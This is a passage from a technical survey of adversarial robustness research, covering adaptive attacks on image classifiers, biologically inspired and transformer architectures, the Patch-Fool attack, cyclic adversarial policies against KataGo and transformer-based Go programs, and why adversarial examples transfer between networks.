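With 100 pictures, the 11.3% accuracy under attack has a margin of error of about six points, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between it and 61.8%. The 11.3% may also be too high, because the final round of tuning made the attack much stronger and more tuning might strengthen it further.

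*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a similar gap for a design that places a small convolutional network with a skip connection in front of a classifier. A random ensemble of such networks had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The front end is fully differentiable, so a network can mask its gradients without rounding, thresholds or sorting.

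### The error in the first attack report

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracies near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains why those figures were wrong. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code clipped the change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image.

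The changes therefore added up, and when Fort reran the code, the largest change to any colour value was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and about 30.5 after four. Twenty rounds could in principle reach 160 levels, well over half the brightness range, and one of the attacked pictures that Fort reproduces had changed by 83 levels. Zhang and colleagues put the excess at ten times the budget. Their first author confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

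Unlike most evaluation errors, this one could make a network look less robust than it is. The attack's successes included images outside the threat model, so accuracy under the attack was not an upper bound on robust accuracy. Comparing each final image with its original would have revealed the problem.

After the correction, the defence keeps somewhat more accuracy than the first version reported, but the main conclusion stands. Fort disputes that the defence is as weak as the re-evaluation suggests, noting that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration version. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger network that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, under an adaptive attack that stayed within the budget.

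A figure just above 20% would be more than the 14% left in the demonstration version, but less than half of the 46.29% originally reported for a single network of this kind and about half of the 42.67% that led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. Fort's list of publications on ML Anthology, which runs to 2026, includes no revised version of the defence.

### Readable gradients

The network's gradients also provided evidence for this defence. Repeatedly changing a picture of a frog to raise an ordinary network's score for "truck" produces a grainy frog, but with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network, the changes begin to look like parts of a truck. Researchers call gradients that produce such recognisable changes perceptually aligned, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as perhaps even more convincing than the defence's resistance to standard attacks.

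Readable gradients were worth taking seriously because they had appeared in more than one kind of robust network. Earlier work had found them in adversarially trained networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them in networks that use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Since the two methods work quite differently, Kaur and colleagues thought that readable gradients might be a general property of robust classifiers.

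Fort and Lakshminarayanan relied on the reverse claim. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. This doesn't follow from the earlier findings, because even if all robust networks have readable gradients, many fragile ones could have them too.

The best support for the reverse claim comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They trained networks to have readable gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust, with better alignment bringing more robustness. Training for readable gradients therefore seems to help, but producing them in a different way need not. *Ensemble everything everywhere* is a clear counterexample, with readable gradients but only 11.3% accuracy under attack.

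A simpler explanation for the readable pictures is that they may come mostly from the use of several resolutions, whether or not the network also has grainy adversarial examples that its gradient does not reveal. In the original paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained classifiers, which had not been made robust, by adding together perturbations at several resolutions. These attacks also produced recognisable images, good enough for the classifiers to be used as image generators. A perturbation built partly from coarse blocks tends to have large, smooth shapes, and the gradient of a network that takes shrunken copies of an image as input has a similar bias.

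Fort goes further and argues that some successful attacks should not count against the network, because they change what people see too. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible classes. Most people chose the same classes as the network, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain.

If that happened often, 8/255 would be too large a budget for pictures this small. But two selected pictures and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence of how often it happens. The problem would also affect every network tested at this budget, yet the best adversarially trained ones still label more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack.

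### VOneNet

Joel Dapello and colleagues copied biology more literally in VOneNet, which they introduced in 2020. It replaces the first layer of an ordinary convolutional network with a fixed model of V1, the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the parts of this front end:

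1. A bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The designers drew the filters' settings at random from distributions measured in real neurons, and training leaves them unchanged.
2. Two kinds of channel, 256 of each. One imitates simple cells, which respond when light and dark stripes line up with the filter. The other imitates complex cells, which are less sensitive to the stripes' exact position.
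3. A noise generator that imitates the irregular firing of neurons.

The noise grows with the signal, as it does in V1. For an activation z, the front end passes on

$$\tilde z = z + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal{N}(0,\,|az+b|), \qquad a = 0.35,\; b = 0.07$$

where the second number in brackets is the variance. An activation of 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9, nearly twice its own size, while an activation of 10 gets about 5.4. Strong responses therefore remain easier to tell apart from the noise than weak ones. The layers after the front end train in the usual way, without adversarial examples.

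VOneNet's designers tested a version built on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 1/255, it kept 29.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Because the network's noise might have weakened the attack, they also varied the step size and the number of gradients averaged at each step. Averaging 128 gradients lowered accuracy only to 26.0%, and with the best step size, averaging more than 16 didn't make the attack stronger. Using five to ten random restarts didn't strengthen it either.

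They then switched the noise off during both attack and classification. The network kept 70% of its gain in robustness, so most of the gain came from weights adapted to noisy V1 features during training, not from noise disrupting the attack. Adding noise of similar size to an ordinary ResNet-50 helped much less. These checks still used PGD, but they make a real gain at this small budget quite plausible.

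The gain looks very different at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, which is eight times as large. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 front end on a small convolutional network and attacked it at 8/255. They used 20-step PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step, and the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks.

| Small CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
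|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 front end without noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Random fixed filters with V1 noise | 68.26% | 0.07% | 11.26% |
| Wavelet front end with uniform noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

PGD reduces the V1 network's accuracy to 9.47%, while the adversarially trained network's lowest accuracy is 26.18%. Under AutoAttack alone, the V1 network appears slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one. As with the deep equilibrium models, a simpler attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did. The V1 network's true accuracy under attack may be lower still, because the attack averaged ten gradients per step here, and on ImageNet it kept getting stronger until it averaged 16.

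Su and Kempe attribute the difference between their results and the original ones to attack strength. But their experiment also used smaller images and a much smaller network, so it doesn't refute the gain at 1/255. Neither the filters nor the noise gave meaningful robustness alone, which shows that they depend on each other.

Su and Kempe's own proposal replaces the V1 model with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters that needs no measurements from monkeys, and then adds noise of the same strength everywhere. With a noise level of 0.2, this network kept 24.84% accuracy under PGD, far more than the V1 version, but the noise lowered its clean accuracy. Without noise, the network had 76.44% clean accuracy and 0.04% under PGD.

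AutoAttack again did much less damage than PGD, which suggests that the noise hindered it and that a stronger attack might also lower the wavelet network's 24.84%. That figure is already slightly below the adversarially trained network's 26.18%, and the wavelet network's clean accuracy is 12 points lower.

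## Replacing convolution with attention, in image classifiers and in Go

Nearly all the image classifiers discussed so far are convolutional, even the spiking networks and those that contain a numerical solver. A vision transformer replaces convolution with self-attention. Self-attention is smooth, with no rounding, jumps or random numbers to disrupt an attacker's gradient, so PGD and AutoAttack should work about as well on a vision transformer as on an ordinary network. The main difficulty is again separating the effect of the architecture from that of the training, and the networks being compared often differ in size too.

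### Convolution and self-attention

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 positions, across the picture and applies the same weights at each position. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, so the network can combine information from distant parts of the picture only after several layers.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. From every token i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, using learned weights, and self-attention then mixes the values:

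$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share that patch j contributes to the new version of patch i. For example, if there are three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 inside the exponential, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every patch can therefore affect every other patch in the first layer. A transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

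Researchers expected transformers to be robust mainly because of this wide reach. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, summarise the argument from earlier papers that convolutional networks rely on local features, which small local changes can disturb, while transformers rely more on relations across the whole picture. Several early experiments seemed to support this.

### A comparison with matched networks

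Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that those experiments were unfair. A typical experiment compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with a transformer that had about 86 million. The training data, the number of passes over it and the data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures) could also differ.

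They chose DeiT-S instead, a transformer with about 22 million weights, and trained it and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes. Accuracy on clean pictures was almost identical, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. But 0.001 is only a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, the accuracy of both networks fell to 0%.

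Without adversarial training, transformers are therefore more robust than convolutional networks, but the advantage is of little use. One earlier benchmark found transformers more robust, while another found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute this disagreement to different perturbation budgets and recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead of reporting it at a single point.

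Adversarial training makes a fair comparison harder. Bai and colleagues generated the training examples with a single PGD step at 4/255. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. The transformer is usually trained with strong augmentation, and attacking the augmented images made them too hard to learn from. When the researchers increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%.

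Neither network trained well with the other's recipe. With the recipe for convolutional networks, DeiT-S's accuracy fell by 6.6 points on clean images and by 8.4 points under 100-step PGD. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, AdamW, and became unstable with the transformer's augmentation.

One ingredient that did carry over was GELU, the activation function transformers normally use. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. It resembles ReLU but has no kink. It turns inputs of −1 and 1 into −0.16 and 0.84, where ReLU gives 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50 and repeated the adversarial training.

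| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the convolutional network trails the transformer by 9.09 points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation closes the whole gap, probably because it gives the attack used in training better gradients. In all three rows, accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by a similar amount, between 4.8 and 5.9 points, so nothing here suggests that one of the networks is masking its gradients.

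The result removes the evidence for an advantage of attention, because a convolutional network of the same size reached the same accuracy with a change unrelated to attention. It doesn't prove that convolution and attention are equally robust in general, since the two networks still used different optimisers and augmentation, and the table compares only one workable recipe for each.

Training also explained a much larger gap under a different attack. The texture patch attack covers up to 10% of the picture with a few patches and optimises their patterns. With four patches and no adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Bai and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 with the three augmentations used to train DeiT-S. RandAug applies random distortions, MixUp blends two pictures, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another.

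| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean | Texture patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| No strong augmentation | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix gives most of the improvement, which makes sense, since a network trained with it has already seen many pictures with part of another picture pasted in. The last row is the closest match for DeiT-S, which used all three, and there the two networks are less than a point apart. With the best combination, ResNet-50 also stayed ahead of DeiT-S when the attack used ten patches, at 34.5% against 28.9%.

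### Larger networks and later recipes

Later work has not consistently found either architecture more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists two studies that changed the training. In the first, from 2022, transformers did not necessarily beat convolutional networks after standard training. In the second, from 2024, an extra penalty during training made transformers more robust than convolutional networks.

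Liu and colleagues, however, concluded from a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models that adversarial training works much better on transformers. Their best architecture was Swin, a transformer that applies attention within local windows and builds up to larger ones. It kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255, which they attributed to its layered structure and self-attention. They thought these features helped the network focus on global features.

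More recent figures weaken that explanation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255.

| Network | Type | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
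| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy rises roughly with network size, regardless of type. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three, so its last place is weak evidence about convolution. The fairest comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size and had similar training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, but with 1,000 images each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Any advantage from attention at this scale is therefore small.

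### Patch-Fool

Fu and colleagues suspected that transformers had looked robust because the usual attacks suited convolutional networks. When they ran PGD on a transformer, the attention weights in the deeper layers hardly changed. They therefore designed Patch-Fool to attack the attention. It changes only one of an image's 196 patches, with no limit on the size of the change.

A single patch can matter a great deal because attention weights depend on scores that the attacker can influence. In the example with three patches, raising the last score from 0 to 4 lifts that patch's weight from 0.09 to 0.84. To measure the influence of patch p in layer l, Fu and colleagues add up the attention it receives from every token i in every head h:

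$$s_p^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_{ip}^{(l,h)}$$

The attack uses this sum to choose a patch and again to decide what to put in it:

1. Run the clean picture through the network and select the patch with the highest sum in the fifth layer. In later layers each token already contains information from many patches, which makes it a poorer guide to the input.
2. Change the pixels of that patch over 250 gradient steps to raise the classification loss plus 0.002 times the patch's attention, summed over all layers.
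3. Whenever the two gradients conflict, remove the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss.

The third step was essential for the attention term to help on DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S. The attack without the attention term left 22.12% accuracy. Simply adding the two losses weakened the attack, leaving 63.46%, while the version that resolves conflicts left 18.95%.

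A ResNet has no attention weights, so the researchers picked the patch with the largest average gradient. On 2,500 ImageNet images, DeiT-S was 18.70 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.001, but 16.31 points less accurate under Patch-Fool with a single patch.

For the smaller pair, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, nearly all of the reversal seems to have come from allowing unlimited changes in one patch, not from tailoring the attack to attention. A cruder version of the attack, which chose the patch at random and ignored attention, already reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.41%. Choosing the patch by attention lowered this only to 6.25%, while ResNet-50 kept 24.00% under the strongest choice of patch. The attention loss mattered more for DeiT-B. Without it, DeiT-B was level with ResNet-152, at 22.12% against 22.64%.

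PGD and Patch-Fool have different threat models. PGD may change every pixel by a tiny amount, while Patch-Fool may replace a small square with anything, and a person would notice the square. Patch-Fool therefore doesn't reveal adversarial examples that PGD missed within its own budget. The best evidence on this point comes from Fu and colleagues' milder version of Patch-Fool, which caps the change to each pixel. The figures are for one patch.

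| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer keeps its lead at 32/255, four times the strictest cap in the table, and loses it only when the changes become very large. The pattern is similar when the attacker is limited in how many pixels it can alter. When it could alter 0.05% of the picture's pixels, all in a single patch, DeiT-S led by 68.99% to 57.01%. At 0.40%, which is most of a patch, DeiT-S trailed by 16.63% to 26.52%. But when the attacker could spread the same 0.40% over the whole picture, DeiT-S led again, by 6.77% to 0.36%.

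The unlimited patch is a legitimate test because an attacker could plausibly put a sticker on an object. It refutes the general claim that transformers are more robust, but not the narrower claim that they are more robust to small changes. The narrower claim has a weakness too, because Fu and colleagues used the published weights of both networks without matching their training, which Bai and colleagues tried to do. Other kinds of change give other rankings. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets to subtle changes in the phases of an image's frequency components.

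### The cyclic attack on Go programs

The same architectural change can also be tested in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacker has to reach a confusing position through legal moves, whereas an attacker of an image classifier can alter pixels.

The target is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined, and more visits per move make the program stronger.

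*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo. An adversary program lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, even though it otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the paper's authors also learned the attack and used it by hand to beat several other superhuman programs.

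Those programs all used convolutional networks, or probably did where the code is secret. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on larger groups. A 40-block network like KataGo's is deep enough for information to cross the board, but convolution was suspected of making the local rule easier to learn than the correct one. If so, a network with attention, in which every part of the board can affect every other part from the first layer, might not have the weakness.

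### A Go program built on a transformer

To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional middle of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer whose patches cover 2 by 2 points. They kept KataGo's input features, output layers and general training method. The program learned entirely from games against itself, so it could not pick up the weakness by copying a convolutional player. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor.

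They also measured the transformer's strength, because a weak player would have made the test meaningless. They estimated that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above the best human rating on record with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other largely because it misplayed a notoriously difficult opening, as early versions of KataGo also did.

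The adversary had less access than in most of the image experiments. It could run the transformer on any position and see the output, but it did not have the weights and could not compute gradients. During a game, its search queried the transformer to predict the transformer's replies. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

Tseng and colleagues first tested the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. It won 2.5% of games against the transformer playing at 512 visits. This rate is low, but a program that loses to amateurs should not beat a professional-level player at all. They then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, gradually raising the transformer's visits from 1 to 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training.

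Testing the new network against only the original adversary would have given a misleading robustness figure of 97.5%. The fixed adversary was a poor test of the new network. Gradient masking cannot explain the error, because the attacker had no gradients.

The paper also covers two defences that keep convolution and add adversarial training. The adversary's compute in the table includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

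| Go program | Visits per move | Games the adversary won | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on some cyclic positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer, no adversarial training | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high partly because the transformer's own training was short and most of the adversary's total compute went into beating the original KataGo. Still, the extra training to attack the transformer took 409 GPU-days, almost three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer itself. A human expert who had studied the games, however, beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help. The attack on the transformer was the easiest of those the expert reproduced against defended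 programs.

For a closer comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network from scratch with the same kind of self-play. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack was not specific to attention. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which the researchers took as a hint that transformers may be marginally more robust at equal strength.

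The adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, although a smaller board should have helped the transformer if its 16 layers were too few to analyse a ring that spans much of the board. The researchers also built a position by hand on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone, breaking the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. At 2,048 visits the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly, so search can correct the error on a small board when the capture is near enough to find.

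This pair of positions is perhaps the clearest evidence in the paper, because the two boards are almost identical and the error appears only on the one with the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the cyclic weakness, but leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would remove it. They mainly suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same weakness is unlikely to discover it.

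In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post presenting these results, a commenter who had earlier blamed convolution conceded the point but said the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. KataGo's developer replied that it was still a cyclic attack and that the particular variant an adversary settles on probably means little.

A network that mixes convolution with attention gave a more hopeful result, though on a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternate convolutional and transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network on a million human games, then tested both on positions from 24 recorded games of the original adversary. The error in recognising the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one,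 and what they call the attack probability was 70.44% and 23.91% respectively.

The mixed network seems to handle these positions better, and it plays better in general. But the adversary played the 24 games against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games before the adversary adapted to it and 78% afterward, so the 23.91% is a poor predictor of how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained against it.

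### Why weaknesses carry over

It is odd that two networks which compute such different functions should share adversarial examples at all. One explanation puts the cause in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain many faint patterns that really do help to predict the label, although people don't notice them and small changes can reverse them. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change δ within the budget:

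$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If a feature agrees with the label by 0.3 on average and an attacker can always shift it by 0.5, its average under attack is −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on similar pictures will tend to learn some of the same features, whether they use convolution or attention. An attack that reverses those features in one network will often fool the other.

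In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. A frog that the network now classified as a truck was labelled a truck in the new training set. To a person, nearly all the labels in this set are wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures when the new classes were random. When every class was always changed to the same other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The slight alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

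Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* with a way to construct adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on relabelled versions of these examples learned nothing useful about normal pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are accidents of one particular network. This is compatible with the earlier relabelling experiment, which proved that useful non-robust features exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Such features can explain the adversarial examples that networks share, but they explain little about the rest, which an attacker with access to the weights can use just as well.

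If architectures share vulnerabilities because fragile features help them classify the training data, then training a new architecture on the same data in the same way still favors those features. Adversarial training removes this advantage because features that the attack can reverse stop being useful during training. This fits Bai and colleagues' results. Under attack at 4/255, both architectures had 0% accuracy without adversarial training and about 35% with it.

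How often adversarial examples transfer also depends on the attack. Earlier work cited by Fu and colleagues found that they do not transfer readily between convolutional networks and transformers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used a method that transfers better than PGD. It averages gradients over copies of the picture that range from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum from step to step. They adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they computed attacks on small networks and applied them to larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 16/255. The table shows the average accuracy of the networks under attack.

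| Attack computed on | Target with adversarial training | Target with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with adversarial training | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Networks with ordinary training | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks from adversarially trained networks transferred best to both kinds of target. Both rows of the left column have the same targets, so their lower accuracy on clean pictures can't explain the difference there. Attacks from adversarially trained networks also transferred better than attacks from ordinary ones from convolution to attention and in the other direction.

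Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. This extends the account of Ilyas and colleagues rather than confirming it, since the features that transfer best here are the more robust ones. Much of the transfer may be due to the large perturbation budget. At 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, an attacker can alter features that would have withstood a smaller change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adversarially trained networks share as many adversarial examples at 4/255.

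Robust networks also make different errors from one another. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of their four adversarially trained networks disagreed, with one confident of, say, a lion and the other of a race car. They searched for these pictures with an image generator and without gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected the search. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Because the networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, their agreement with people had to average 50%, but one architecture could have agreed with people much more often than the others. Instead, all four networks agreed with individual participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants agreed with them at least 85.0% of the time. Neither the convolutional networks nor the transformers had learned to separate the classes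 as people do.

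## Architectural gains that hold under adversarial training

Replacing convolution with attention made little difference once the networks matched in size and training. Smaller changes within convolutional networks have helped more. Several groups changed the activation function, the network's shape or the connections between its blocks, adversarially trained the old and new networks the same way, and tested both with AutoAttack. The redesigned networks usually score one to three points higher on CIFAR-10, with larger gains on ImageNet.

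### Smooth activation functions

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients both to find the adversarial examples and to update the weights. They compared ReLU with a smooth approximation, parametric softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

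With their setting of α = 10, the slope is 0.27 at −0.1 and 0.73 at 0.1, where ReLU's slope is 0 and 1.

Smooth Adversarial Training tested whether better gradients help when generating the training attacks, when updating the weights, or both. It kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the derivative of softplus only in the backward pass. Attackers make the same kind of substitution in BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), but here it was part of the defender's training. The paper trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested it against 200-step PGD at the same budget.

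| Softplus slope used for | Clean | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary ReLU) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks still compute with ReLU, so the 3.9-point gain comes entirely from better training. Training improves partly because the smooth slope makes the training attack stronger. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the smooth slope lowered accuracy under the single-step attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. By contrast, the jumps in k-winners-take-all weakened the training attack.

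Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. The best result, 42.3%, came from SiLU, which multiplies its input by a smooth step between 0 and 1. Two further experiments suggest that smoothness caused the gains. One tested a function that, like ReLU, is zero for negative inputs but curves smoothly upwards from there. It reached 40.3%. The other varied the parameter of ELU, which is smooth at only one setting. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points as Xie and colleagues moved away from that setting, but by 0.5 points with a version that is smooth at every setting.

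The size of the gain depends on how weak the training attack was. Bai and colleagues' nine-point gain from GELU under AutoAttack also came with single-step training. But *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 34.96% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-50 with ReLU and standard multi-step training, about half a point below the GELU network. Other parts of the training differed too, but a stronger training attack probably gives a ReLU network much of the gain that a smooth activation would. Xie and colleagues had strengthened the training attack only slightly, from one step to two, which gained 0.6 points.

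On CIFAR-10 the benefit is smaller and less reliable. In Xie and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, GELU gained 0.7 points and softplus 2.3, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports gains of 0.8 and 1.13 points for SiLU, with no consistent order among the other functions. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases under a basic training recipe. SiLU did better only with a longer recipe that also averaged the weights over time.

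### Width and depth

A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Most of its layers sit in three stages of five blocks each, and image resolution falls from one stage to the next. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained all 125 versions with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. The standard WideResNet-34-10 ranked 45th under 20-step PGD. The top-ranked version had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many weights as the standard network. Narrowing the last stage from a width of 10 to 4 worked about as well, but removing that stage lowered robustness by two points.

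Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change with the input:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

The second formula bounds the expected constant for a network with random weights, where layer j has hⱼ units and weights with standard deviation σⱼ. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others contributes a factor of 20σ, and one connecting 400 to 400 contributes 40σ. Extra width therefore raises the bound, and so does extra depth when these factors exceed 1.

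This alone would favour the smallest network, but adversarial training also needs capacity. When the researchers shrank their best design to a quarter of its width, accuracy under PGD fell from 54.99% to 50.90%. The evidence for narrowing the last stage in particular comes from measurements on trained networks, not from the formula. Narrowing the last stage made the network's output steadier, while narrowing the first did not. The researchers suspect this is because the last stage is closest to the output.

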